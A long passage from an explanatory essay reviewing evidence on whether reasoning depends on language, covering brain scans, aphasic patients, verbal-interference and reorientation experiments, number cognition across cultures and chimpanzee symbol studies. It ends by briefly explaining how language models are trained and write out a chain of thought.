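Hard syllogisms and hard patterns produced no significant extra activity in the language areas. Discovering a rule did (p = 0.02), but the increase was only about a sixth of that for sentences, and the language areas were less active than when people read meaningless strings. Some participants may have named the numbers or described a rule to themselves, which would suggest that words help a little. But so little activity would be surprising if people relied mainly on the language system to solve these problems. Kean and colleagues accept, however, that this kind of scan could miss a very brief use of language.

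The syllogisms are harder to interpret. The language areas were nearly as active during both easy and hard problems as during ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues attribute this to reading the problems, which is surely part of the explanation. But subtracting activity during easy problems from activity during hard ones also removes anything that language contributes equally to both. If participants silently recited every argument, this comparison might not reveal it. It shows only that the extra work in a harder deduction happens outside the language areas. The rule and pattern tasks avoid this problem because they contain no sentences to read.

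Monti, Osherson and colleagues had earlier used a similar design in *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, with easy and hard deductions of matched linguistic complexity. In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) compared two kinds of argument. Some depended on logical words, such as the inference from "If both X and Z then not Y" to "If Y then either not X or not Z". Others depended on grammar, such as the inference from "It was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y taking X". The 15 participants judged whether each argument was valid and, at other times, whether the sentences were grammatical.

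Language areas were more active when participants judged the arguments that depended on grammar than when they only checked whether the sentences were grammatical. Judging the logical arguments produced no such increase, even though the method could detect extra language processing. Kean and colleagues object that such grammatical tasks also engage areas that respond to mental effort in general, so the two kinds of argument may have differed in more than their use of language.

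The scans also suggest that reasoning involves more than one process. Discovering rules and solving hard patterns strongly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks. Hard syllogisms did not engage this network more than easy ones, but they did engage other frontal and parietal areas. A result for one kind of reasoning may therefore not hold for the others, so each kind needs its own test.

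### Two men with very little grammar

If scans had missed a small but essential contribution from language, people who have lost most of their language should struggle with the puzzles. S.A., who was 78 when Kean and colleagues studied him, had lost much of his language at 45 after an infection damaged the left side of his brain. He appears to be the S.A. who passed false-belief tests in research published in 2000. G.S. was 50 and had had a stroke at 48. Neither could reliably use grammar to tell who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

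S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules, and G.S. worked out 39 of 40. Their performance didn't differ significantly from that of 40 healthy people of similar ages. G.S. drew diagrams of some rules, including a rule for reversing a list.

S.A. and G.S. also took a matrix test similar to the one Chelsea found so hard. They got 25 and 26 of 30 right, respectively, both well above average for their ages. Their success suggests that her difficulty was not caused by a lack of grammar while she was solving the problems.

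Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare. Kean and colleagues point out that success in people with milder aphasia would be weaker evidence, because they might be reasoning with the language they had left. S.A. had also had 33 years to find new ways of solving problems, so his methods may not be typical. This is less likely to be true of G.S., who had had only two years. Scans of healthy people also suggest that adults don't need language while they reason.

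The two men did not attempt the syllogisms, which would have required them to understand sentences. Matrix problems involve some deduction, since a person has to rule out pieces that don't fit, but they also involve induction. So the evidence that people can do pure deduction after losing their grammar is still incomplete. Kean and colleagues call for nonverbal tests of deduction.

Both men had language throughout childhood, so their success doesn't show that people can learn to reason without it. Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence that young children's brains already separate language from other kinds of thinking, and they think this counts against a role for language in early reasoning. But children old enough for these brain scans have usually had several years of language and may have learned to reason with its help.

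### Arithmetic without the grammar of sentences

In arithmetic, as in grammar, the order of the parts shows what role each one plays. "The man killed the lion" means something different from "The lion killed the man", just as 59 − 13 differs from 13 − 59. If people used the grammar of their language to keep track of these roles, losing that grammar should make them confuse the two subtractions.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. None did better than chance at matching 100 sentences like the ones about the lion to pictures. Yet they got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 subtractions right, including those with negative answers, and did almost as well at division.

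The three men could also use brackets. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would get 24. The men solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 such problems. Only seven of their 52 mistakes came from working through the numbers in the wrong order, so most were not failures to understand the structure.

S.A. and S.O. are unlikely to have still been calculating with number words, because they handled digits almost perfectly but often failed with the words. For numbers above 20, S.A. matched a spoken number to the right digits less than half the time. S.O. could seldom write the word for a quantity of counters. P.R. had less trouble with number words, but he had to count up from one to say how many counters there were, so he had no way of saying "zero".

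S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, and all three had learned arithmetic while they still had language. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, but their results show that an adult who has already learned it can still do it without grammar.

### Sixty stroke patients, and then eighty-one

The main evidence that language matters to adult reasoning comes from larger groups of patients. In the first experiment by Baldo and colleagues, 60 people with strokes on the left side of the brain attempted the picture-story task that Chelsea had done badly on. The 37 with aphasia scored 35% on average, compared with 61% for the 23 without it. The difference remained significant after Baldo and colleagues controlled for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage.

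For comparison, the same people pointed out what was missing from drawings, which takes less reasoning. Those with aphasia again scored lower (49% compared with 69%), but the difference was not significant after the same adjustments. Baldo and colleagues conclude that people with aphasia have particular trouble with reasoning.

The groups differed by 26 percentage points on the story task and by about 20 on the drawings, but Baldo and colleagues don't report testing whether those two gaps differed from each other. Without that test, the results don't establish that aphasia affected reasoning more. Compared with the norms for their ages, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired on the drawings, but only five were on the story task.

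Baldo and colleagues also gave the participants a face-matching test. The groups scored 81% and 84%, so people with aphasia weren't worse at everything. But high scores on an easy test can hide a general problem that appears only on harder ones.

An earlier study by the same group provides better evidence of a specific difficulty. People with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with the Raven's matrices problems that required relational reasoning, as Chelsea did. The researchers did test this difference directly.

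In another experiment, 81 stroke patients took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. They matched cards showing coloured shapes to four sample cards, without knowing whether to match by colour, shape or number. The experimenter told them only whether each choice was correct, and changed the rule without warning. The 46 people with aphasia completed 2.6 of six sorts on average, compared with 4.4 for the 35 without it. Those who understood speech better tended to do better. The seven people with the most severe difficulty understanding speech completed at most one sort each.

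These results fit the idea that people use words to keep track of a rule, for example by telling themselves "colour, not shape". But card sorting also requires memory and the ability to abandon a rule that has stopped working, and this experiment had no comparison task to show whether the patients had broader problems.

Kean and colleagues attribute such results to strokes that damage neighbouring systems. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of the damage, but strokes of the same size can affect different places. Baldo and colleagues also accept that language and reasoning may depend on separate networks that overlap.

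### Which part of language do the patients still have?

Baldo and colleagues have a more serious objection to case studies like those of S.A. and G.S. They argue that patients with severe grammatical problems often keep what they call core language, the ability to understand and produce meaningful words, and may also keep some inner speech. People with Wernicke's aphasia may speak fluently but have trouble understanding words and producing meaningful ones. Baldo and colleagues think these patients are the best test of whether reasoning needs language, and most of them reasoned badly.

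The objection applies to S.A. In Varley and colleagues' study, he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, so he might use single words as reminders while solving a puzzle. His success is strong evidence against the view that reasoning uses the grammar of a natural language, but words could still help in some other way.

One of Baldo and colleagues' patients weakens their argument. This person had Wernicke's aphasia but scored 70% on the story task. Baldo and colleagues describe this as moderately impaired, but stroke patients without aphasia averaged only 61%. A possible dissociation like this matters more than several failures, so this person's language and reasoning would be worth testing much more thoroughly.

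Different reasoning tasks may also depend on language to different degrees. Baldo and colleagues point out that a patient with severe aphasia who passed false-belief tasks did very badly at card sorting. They claim only that language supports the more difficult kinds of reasoning, not that it is indispensable. The case studies and the group studies are compatible if most people find words useful for reasoning but some can reason without them.

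### Reasoning while talking

If healthy people use inner speech to reason, saying something irrelevant aloud should interfere with their reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Evans had proposed that people reason with a verbal process that follows logic and a nonverbal one that produces biases. *Visual and Verbal Processing in Reasoning* (Brooks, 1984) tested this proposal in several experiments. In the first, which Brooks and Evans published in 1981, people solved problems containing "if" statements while repeating digits aloud. They reasoned as logically as people who stayed silent, and when they had nothing extra to remember, they also answered faster.

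Brooks ran four experiments of this kind on "if" problems. Talking tended to make people less logical, but the effect was marked in only one experiment. When Brooks encouraged people to use visual information, their reasoning became more logical, which is hard to fit with the idea that only the verbal process follows logic.

People may instead need attention to reason, whatever form their thoughts take. *Conditional reasoning with a spatial content requires visuo-spatial working memory* reports that Toms, Morris and Ward (1993) found that people reasoned worse with "if" statements when a second task required planning and control, but not when it only occupied their short-term memory for speech sounds or images. The paper's later experiment, with 42 participants, found a similar pattern for problems that weren't about space.

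Baldo and colleagues, however, cite studies in which repeating syllables or irrelevant words made healthy adults worse at solving problems, while tapping a rhythm was much less disruptive. They take this as evidence that language itself contributes to reasoning. But as in the experiments with false-belief tasks, tapping may simply be easier than talking.

Kean and colleagues also argue that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas that produce and recognise speech sounds, rather than those that handle words and grammar. If so, this weakens the evidence on both sides. Brooks's participants could have repeated digits while still using grammar to reason, so their success doesn't show that they reasoned without language.

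Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed about a hundred studies of verbal interference. They concluded that inner language probably helps people remember things that have names, do mental arithmetic and remind themselves what to do next. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about visual details that are hard to name. Even where inner language helps, the findings don't imply that people can't do the task another way.

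People also differ in whether talking helps them reason. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which older adults did better on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud. But they also cite research in which talking to oneself helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning and could disrupt it in East Asian Americans. This difference would be odd if everyone reasoned in words.

### People who report no inner voice

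Researchers can also compare people who differ in how much they talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), who proposed the name "anendophasia" for having no inner speech, compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictures rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people use inner speech to remind themselves which task comes next.

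The trouble with rhymes suggests that people who report little inner speech really do differ from others, but the experiments didn't test logical reasoning. Some of these people also said they had used other strategies, such as talking aloud.

The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor later described losing her inner speech after a stroke on the left side of her brain. Baldo and colleagues relate that she found it harder to reason and began thinking in pictures. Her memories suggest what losing inner speech is like, but the stroke may well have affected her reasoning in other ways too.

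### Do these methods measure the right thing?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers have a different idea of what language is. *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (Watumull, 2024) applies it in a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues. In this view, language is a system inside an individual's mind, built on an operation called Merge. Merge combines two items into a set, which it can then combine with something else. For example, it could combine "the" with "shop" and then make that phrase part of a sentence. Speaking and listening are considered only ways of using the system.

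Watumull argues that aphasia and brain scans show how people use language, not whether they have the underlying knowledge. Chomsky calls the knowledge "competence" and its use "performance". As an analogy, Watumull points out that some people can't read but have normal language, and nobody concludes from this that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading.

On this account, S.A. might still know English grammar but be unable to use it to speak or understand. That is possible, but his reasoning would then need access to knowledge he can't use for any ordinary linguistic purpose, even reading a short sentence. Varley and colleagues consider a more precise version of the idea, in which language and mathematics share a general system for building structures, and aphasia cuts language off from it while leaving mathematics connected. They think this would fit their results, but they also consider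 it possible that language and mathematics have separate systems.

Monti and colleagues similarly allow that the language of thought might have the same form as the underlying logical structure that linguists attribute to sentences, and that the brain might use this form well beyond the usual language areas. Reasoning would then share a logical form with language even when those areas are inactive.

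But neither possibility would show that reasoning needs English or any other natural language. Watumull himself extends the system to music and numbers, and calls it "effectively a 'language of thought'". If "language" covers any system that combines parts into structured wholes, S.A.'s bracket calculations count as language, and an animal's reasoning might too. Kean and colleagues did not set out to test whether thought needs language in this sense.

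Watumull also complains that Fedorenko and colleagues don't define language or thought, but they do, at least briefly. They describe language as what allows people to produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. Those definitions may be too narrow for Watumull's purposes, but they let researchers test whether someone has lost one capacity and kept the other.

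He goes further, saying that no experiment could refute the claim that putting a thought into words is part of creating it, which he considers obvious from introspection. He also says that people may be using language even when they hear no inner voice, because introspection can be wrong. Distrusting introspection is reasonable, but he then needs some other reason to rely on it for his claim that words are part of creating thoughts.

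### Did anyone have to reason about their own reasoning?

Bermúdez could accept nearly all of these results. He thinks people need language to examine their own thoughts, and most of the puzzles could be solved without doing so. If G.S. guessed that a rule copied the last number to the front and then saw that it didn't, he could try another rule without asking why he had believed the first one. Participants were also told whether their answers were right, so they didn't have to find their own mistakes.

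The syllogism task is closer to Ana's reasoning, because participants had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, as she did when she wondered whether the dark windows really meant it was Monday. But they were given the argument in written sentences, and their language areas were very active. Bermúdez accepts that written sentences can take the place of inner speech, so the participants' success isn't evidence against him. They were also judging an argument someone had given them, rather than doubting a belief of their own.

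Varley and colleagues' patients are a problem for Bermúdez's claim that only natural-language sentences make structure available for inspection. The men couldn't understand a simple sentence. In one task, they received the same sum several times and had to add brackets in different places to get different answers. S.A. and S.O. succeeded with four of five sums, and P.R. with two. They had to look at how the parts of an expression fitted together and then change the arrangement, so mathematical notation also seems to make structure available for inspection. Bermúdez could reply that the men had learned the notation through language, or that rearranging a sum is different from asking whether a belief has good support.

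An experimenter could test this by giving S.A. a page of his own calculations and seeing whether he could find the mistake. He would have to check his own work but wouldn't need to understand a sentence. In the closest existing evidence, an object-sorting study by Langland-Hassan and colleagues, people with impaired inner speech judged their own answers less reliably on the abstract trials, which gives some reason to doubt that he would succeed.

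## Does language make human thought general?

S.A. and G.S. solved puzzles despite having hardly any grammar, but language may have given them many of the concepts they reasoned with, such as number, shape and rule.

A squirrel is very good at finding buried nuts, but this skill seems to help it with little else. Ana, by contrast, combines what she knows about calendars, printed notices and shopkeepers to work out whether she can buy milk. There are two main proposals about how language makes this possible. One is that sentences join pieces of knowledge that would otherwise stay in separate parts of the mind. The other is that words give children concepts that earlier generations took a long time to develop.

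### Sentences that join separate kinds of knowledge

Peter Carruthers argued in 2002 that language joins thoughts from different parts of the mind. He assumes that the mind contains many specialised systems, such as one for the shape of the surroundings and another for objects and their colours, and that each produces thoughts only about its own subject. On his account, the language system can combine these thoughts because it has to receive them from all the other systems in order to put them into speech. Suppose one system produces the thought that a toy is in the corner to the left of a short wall, and another that the toy is near a blue wall. Grammar allows another adjective before "wall", so the language system can form "The toy is to the left of the short blue wall."

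The proposal covers only mixed thoughts of this kind. It doesn't require an inner voice, since Carruthers thinks the grammatical structure can operate unconsciously. He presents the proposal as a fact about how human minds happen to work, and doesn't claim that every possible mind would need language to combine its knowledge.

One difficulty is that "blue" belongs in that sentence only if the short wall and the blue wall are the same wall. Something must recognise this before the language system can combine the two thoughts. Carruthers suggests that perception or recent memory links them. That is reasonable, but it means some of the joining happens before there is a sentence, and it's not clear why a sentence would be needed for the result to guide a search.

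Carruthers also appeals to archaeology. Early humans made good stone tools and knew a lot about animals, but nobody seemed to have made tools from bone or antler before modern humans appeared, perhaps because earlier humans couldn't combine the two kinds of knowledge without language. In 2025, archaeologists seriously weakened this argument by reporting a set of bone tools from Tanzania that are about 1.5 million years old, far older than modern humans.

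### Lost in a rectangular room

The main experimental evidence comes from tests of disoriented people. Suppose someone hides a person's keys in one corner of a rectangular room. The person shuts their eyes, turns round until they lose track of which way they are facing, and then looks for the keys. The diagonally opposite corner has the same shape, with a long wall on the same side. If one of the short walls is blue, the person can tell the two corners apart, but only by using colour together with shape.

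| What the person uses | Right corner | Opposite corner | Other end of the same short wall | Remaining corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shape only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Wall colour only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 1986, the psychologist Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats searched as if they used only the shape of their enclosure, although colours and strong smells distinguished the corners. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke later found the same in children aged 18 to 24 months, while adults went directly to the correct corner.

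Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested whether adults succeed by using a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". Sixteen students searched for keys while repeating newspaper articles from a recording. They divided their searches about equally between the correct corner and the opposite one, as the rats had. Without the recording, they usually chose the correct corner.

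In another experiment, students clapped back a complicated rhythm while they searched. This affected their searches much less than speech did, even though the rhythm was at least as distracting in a separate test of visual search. But that test included only five people for each kind of distraction, so it is weak evidence that the two were equally demanding.

A better reason to take the result seriously is that people still noticed the colour while repeating speech. In one experiment, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white one, then carried both walls out of the room. Eleven of 12 people chose the wall of the right colour. But when the sticker was hidden at one end of a wall, people chose the correct end and were as likely to pick the wrong wall as the right one. They seemed to remember both the colour and the end without being able to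 combine them.

### Do people and animals manage without sentences?

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In the original study, students heard only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) gave 19 students the same vague instructions. They told another 19 that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them a practice trial. Repeating speech made the students with vague instructions worse at using the blue wall, though they still did better than chance. It had no significant effect on the students who had clear instructions and practice.

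Carruthers could reply that the second group had time to form a plan in words before they had to repeat speech. Even if they did, the keys were in a different corner on each trial, so the students had to combine colour and shape afresh each time while their speech systems were busy.

Ratliff and Newcombe also asked 16 students to picture a block letter and classify its corners one by one while they searched. These students did no better with a blue wall in the room than without one, and they did worse than students who repeated speech under the same vague instructions. The letter task required answering "yes" or "no" aloud, so it involved some language, but far less than repeating a newspaper article. Using colour and shape together may depend more on spatial imagination than on sentences.

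If people use grammar to combine information, repeating meaningful sentences should impair their performance more than repeating nonsense syllables. Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009), in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, found no sign of this in 24 students, who did slightly worse with the syllables. The study didn't test the students in the same room without a distraction, so it can't show how much either task disrupted them.

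Many animals can also use both kinds of information. Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe (2013), in *Two Fields Are Better Than One*, list chickens, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants. Defenders of the language account object that these animals usually need a lot of training, whereas human adults succeed at once. Carruthers adds that an animal could use the information in sequence, first finding the coloured wall and then choosing an end of it, without combining the two in a single thought. But this applies equally to people. If the problem can be solved in two steps, an adult's success doesn't show that they combined the information in a single thought.

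Twyman and colleagues report that children as young as 18 months can use a coloured wall to find the right corner if the room is bigger than the tiny one in the original studies. Training can't explain this, and the children are far too young to say "left of the blue wall". Spelke and others suggest that the children use shape to regain their bearings and then treat the colour as a marker for the hiding place. In one of their experiments, a round room held three hiding places, a red cylinder and two identical blue boxes. Children found a sticker hidden in the cylinder, but when it was in one of the boxes, they chose between the boxes at random. Twyman and colleagues answer that the cylinder was small and looked movable, so the children had little reason to trust it as a guide to direction.

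People with global aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language, did as well in the room as people without brain damage. This is strong evidence that adults don't need sentences to combine colour and shape, but it doesn't show whether language helps people develop that ability.

Two studies of deaf people bear on this question. After losing their bearings, early signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language chose the correct corner 67.5% of the time, less often than later signers, whose language was richer. Twyman and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but someone who used only the room's shape would be right half the time, so the early signers did less well than that comparison suggests. They also did worse than later signers on a task that didn't involve losing their bearings, so their difficulty may have been with spatial problems in general.

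Hyde et al. (2010) studied a deaf 13-year-old who had received very little language since infancy. The child could find things using either landmarks or the shape of a space, but did very poorly when a task required both. The joining proposal predicts this pattern, though the study tested only one child.

Hearing children do better on these tasks if an experimenter says that the toy is "at the red wall". But they also do better if the experimenter says "red can help you", which doesn't describe where the toy is, so language may simply draw their attention to the colour. On present evidence, the ability to combine colour and shape doesn't depend on sentences, and there is little reason to think that combining other kinds of knowledge does.

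### Words as ready-made concepts

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Gary Lupyan, Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten argue that a vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that are much easier to learn than to invent. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words, but almost every child who hears one learns it. A word also ensures that everyone in a community learns roughly the same category, which they can then combine with other categories.

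The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar argument in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). He borrows the psychologist Richard Gregory's example of scissors, which take intelligence to invent but make anyone who receives them more capable. Dennett thinks that words are tools of this kind and that each human brain benefits from "the cognitive labors of the others".

Ana's idea of something being out of date is an example. She could in principle have noticed on her own that old timetables, stale bread and last year's gossip have something in common. But having a phrase for this, which other people apply to all sorts of things, makes her much more likely to notice that the paper on her fridge is out of date too.

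Experiments support part of this account. People learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, even if they see the same examples. Verbal interference makes it harder to learn rules and to attend to one feature of an object. Some people with aphasia have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

Lupyan and colleagues accept that the brain's language areas do little during many kinds of reasoning, but reply that one system can influence another without doing its work. For example, people don't see in words, but hearing an object's name can help them detect a picture they would otherwise miss. Likewise, a person might learn a concept through language and later use it without words.

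This reply is convincing, but it also brings the two sides closer together, because Fedorenko and colleagues already agree that language passes on a great deal of knowledge. The two sides still disagree about whether words only pass on concepts that people could have formed anyway, or whether people don't form some concepts without words. Exact number is the best concept for testing this, because researchers can study it without speech in people with very different vocabularies.

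### Counting without number words

People without number words still have a sense of quantity. Like many animals, humans can keep track of three or four things exactly and estimate larger amounts, though less precisely as the amounts grow. Suppose a person's estimates vary around the true number with a standard deviation of 15%. If they try to lay out as many nuts as they have just seen, using estimation alone, they will get the number right about 60% of the time for four nuts but only about 26% of the time for ten.

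In 2004, the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that the Pirahã, a people in the Brazilian Amazon, matched small sets of objects well but made larger and larger errors as the sets grew. Gordon thought their language had words for "one", "two" and "many". Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that it may not even have a word for "one". When the researchers took objects away one at a time from a set of ten, some speakers used the supposed word for "one" when as many as six were left.

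The Pirahã in Frank and colleagues' study could nevertheless match sets exactly when both were in view. If an experimenter laid out a row of spools, they could lay out one balloon for each spool. They made errors when the experimenter hid the spools before they laid out the balloons, or dropped nuts one at a time into a can. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for remembering exact amounts and comparing them across time and place.

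Putting one balloon beside each spool doesn't require knowing how many there are, so success at this task doesn't show that the Pirahã had the concept of exactly seven. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found errors on this task in another village. They pointed out that people in the village Frank and colleagues visited had already been given some lessons with invented number words.

Unlike most people, the Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers, with no money of their own and no tradition of keeping accounts. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) separated language from culture by testing four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who had jobs, handled money and lived among people who counted. The homesigners held up fingers to communicate amounts, but above three they often held up slightly too many or too few. They also made errors when matching larger sets, which required no communication,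 so living among people who counted had not been enough for them to track larger numbers exactly.

The homesigners had never been to school, but neither had the hearing adults with whom Spaepen and colleagues compared them, and the hearing adults did well. The homesigners' lack of number words is therefore a more likely explanation than their lack of schooling. However, they had also missed every conversation about prices, ages and dates, which may be part of the explanation.

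Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) avoided comparing cultures by testing 30 adults from a single group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. They used a statistical model to infer the set size at which each person switched from matching sets exactly to estimating. That size did not exceed the person's highest count.

*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* describes a study in which some participants could count only to about 20, while others reached 40 or more. Both groups did fairly well at simple matching, but the first group's limit showed on more complex tasks. People who can count further may also have had more schooling or more practice with numbers. But that alone wouldn't explain why exact matching stops where counting does, so this is the strongest evidence that large exact numbers depend on a counting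 system.

In their paper with Fedorenko, Gibson and Piantadosi also argue that language is primarily a tool for communication. This is not a contradiction, because people could use language to pass on a counting routine that then becomes a skill separate from the rest of language.

Evidence from Australia conflicts with this. Brian Butterworth and colleagues tested Aboriginal children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that they did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Melbourne children relied on language, while the others used spatial strategies. For example, a child can remember a pattern of counters and rebuild it. This shows that people can sometimes solve exact-number tasks without number words, but a strategy that works for small patterns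 may not work for 23 scattered nuts.

### Does number continue to depend on words?

People who have learned to count often keep using number words in their heads. Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian–English bilinguals new arithmetic in one of their languages. The students recalled exact answers better in the language they had learned them in, but recalled approximate answers and facts about geography equally well in both. Frank and colleagues (2012) found that when verbal interference stopped English speakers from counting, they estimated, much as the Pirahã had.

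But S.A. could calculate with written digits after losing many of his number words, so other symbols can replace those words. Some children learn to calculate by imagining an abacus. In another study, Frank and David Barner found that verbal interference disrupted these children's calculations much less than one would expect if they were calculating with words. Their teachers had used language to teach them the method, but the children used a mental image to carry it out.

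Exact number doesn't require a whole language either. Hyde and colleagues studied a 13-year-old who knew number words and did well at exact arithmetic despite having very little other language. Exact number seems to depend on a fixed series of symbols and a routine for pairing each symbol with one more thing. The homesigners could have used their ten fingers as such a series, but nobody had shown them how to count that way.

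### Chimpanzees with tokens and numerals

Chimpanzees that have learned symbols provide another way to separate the effects of symbols from those of language. In a relational matching test, an animal might see two identical apples and have to choose between a pair of identical shoes and a cup paired with a key. The shoes are the right match because they are identical to each other, as the apples are. The animal has to match the relation between the objects rather than their appearance.

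In 1983, David Premack reported that chimpanzees could match pairs of objects by whether the two objects in each pair were the same or different, but only if they had been through language training. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen (1997) showed that language training was unnecessary. Three chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens, but no language-like system, did as well as Premack's language-trained chimpanzee, Sarah. They got a reward whichever pair they chose, so they couldn't have learned the right answers during the test.

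The tokens may have made the problem easier by giving the animals something concrete to match. A chimpanzee that associates a plastic heart with "same" can think of the heart when it sees the apples and again when it sees the shoes, and then only has to match heart with heart. Clark uses this result to support his view that words turn thoughts into objects.

Symbols helped chimpanzees in a different way in another experiment by Boysen and colleagues. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. The experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee or took it away, and the first chimpanzee got the other dish, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get more sweets. Even after many trials, the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount. When numerals replaced the sweets, those that had learned numerals began choosing the smaller number. As soon as the sweets returned, they went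 back to choosing the larger amount.

These chimpanzees evidently understood the rule but couldn't follow it when they saw the food. The numerals gave them some distance from the food. Distance helps people reason too, because they judge arguments more carefully when they step back from their own conclusions. But the symbols needn't be words. Stephanie Carlson and colleagues found that three-year-olds did better at a similar game when a picture of a mouse stood for the small treat and an elephant for the large one. Symbols aren't essential either, since two orangutans in a 2001 study learned to choose the smaller amount of real food.

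### Words for relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner thinks relational words do for children what the tokens did for the chimpanzees. She holds that children notice how objects look before they notice how the objects are related. The likeness between two dogs is easier to see than the likeness between a sponge and a library, which both take something in and let people get it out again. Hearing the same word in two situations prompts a child to compare them and see what they share. The word then helps the child remember the relation and recognise it elsewhere.

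Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein tested this with a two-box task like the one that homesigners in Istanbul found difficult. The experimenter said things like "I am putting the winner *on* the box" to half of the children, where the winner was the card to look for. The rest heard "right here" instead. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* reports that the children who heard the spatial words did better.

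Both groups saw the same thing, so the words made the difference. The experiment shows that words help children use a relation, but not that words give them the idea of it. The children already understood "on", and they probably couldn't have understood it without some grasp of one thing being on top of another.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) argue instead that language depends on an ability only humans have, which is to think about relations apart from how things look. To understand "Ana gave her brother the timetable", a listener has to grasp the roles of giver and receiver, which anyone could fill. A creature that couldn't think about such roles would get little from learning the words. This would explain why chimpanzees gain so much less from symbols than children do. It also fits the fact that deaf children without access to a language invent gestures and use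 them in a consistent order.

Penn and colleagues also doubt that the matching test shows any understanding of relations. A pair of identical objects has no variety and a pair of different objects has some, so an animal could pass the test by matching the amount of variety, without any idea of sameness.

Animals without symbols have since passed the test too. Joël Fagot and Thompson (2011) reported that six of 29 baboons learned it after thousands of trials. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows that had learned to match objects by colour, shape and number passed it without specific training in matching relations. If these animals understood the relations, symbols aren't necessary for understanding them, and Penn and colleagues are wrong that only humans can do this. If they were just matching how varied the items were, the chimpanzees with tokens may have been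 doing the same, and we lose the best evidence that symbols create relational thought.

Gentner thinks humans have an unusual talent for comparing relations, which helps them learn language, and that language then strengthens the talent. This seems more plausible than the view that language does everything or the view that it does nothing. It explains why tokens don't make chimpanzees reason like children, and also why a few spatial words can improve a child's search. But it is hard to test, because the talent and language would be acting together from a child's first year.

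### Would other symbols do as well?

Other symbols often work as well as words for a particular concept. Tokens can stand for "same" and digits for amounts. But like diagrams, each works for only a limited range of subjects. For example, an abacus can't help someone work out whether Ana's brother has seen the new opening hours. A set of symbols that did everything language does would have to cover any subject, let people combine old symbols in new ways, and let a whole community learn and add to it. Such a system would be a natural language, whether spoken, signed or written.

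It also matters who makes the symbols. The chimpanzees used tokens that people had designed and taught them. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan who learned numerals, needed long training for each new numeral, whereas children eventually realise that each number word means one more than the last. The children in Managua built their sign language themselves, without such teachers, which suggests that humans already have some of the general ability that language is supposed to explain.

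## What do AI systems trained on language show?

Both sides of the debate cite large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from trillions of words that people have written. Some researchers take the models' success as a sign that language produces general intelligence, while others point to fluent models that reason badly.

The models are relevant to three questions: whether text is enough to produce general reasoning, whether a system could learn to reason as generally from something else, and whether the models reason in words. The answers can differ, since a system could learn everything it knows from text and still reason in some other format.

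### How a language model learns and writes out its reasoning

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Suppose the text is "The sign says the shop is shut, but the sign is last year's, so the shop might be". "Blue" or "expensive" would be grammatical, but to favour "open", the model has to learn something about signs and shops. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples and on feedback about its answers.

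A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. The usual solution is for the model to write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. To multiply 23 by 17, a model might write that 23 × 10 is 230 and 23 × 7 is 161, then add them to get 391. Everything it writes becomes part of its input for the next step.

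### Is text enough?

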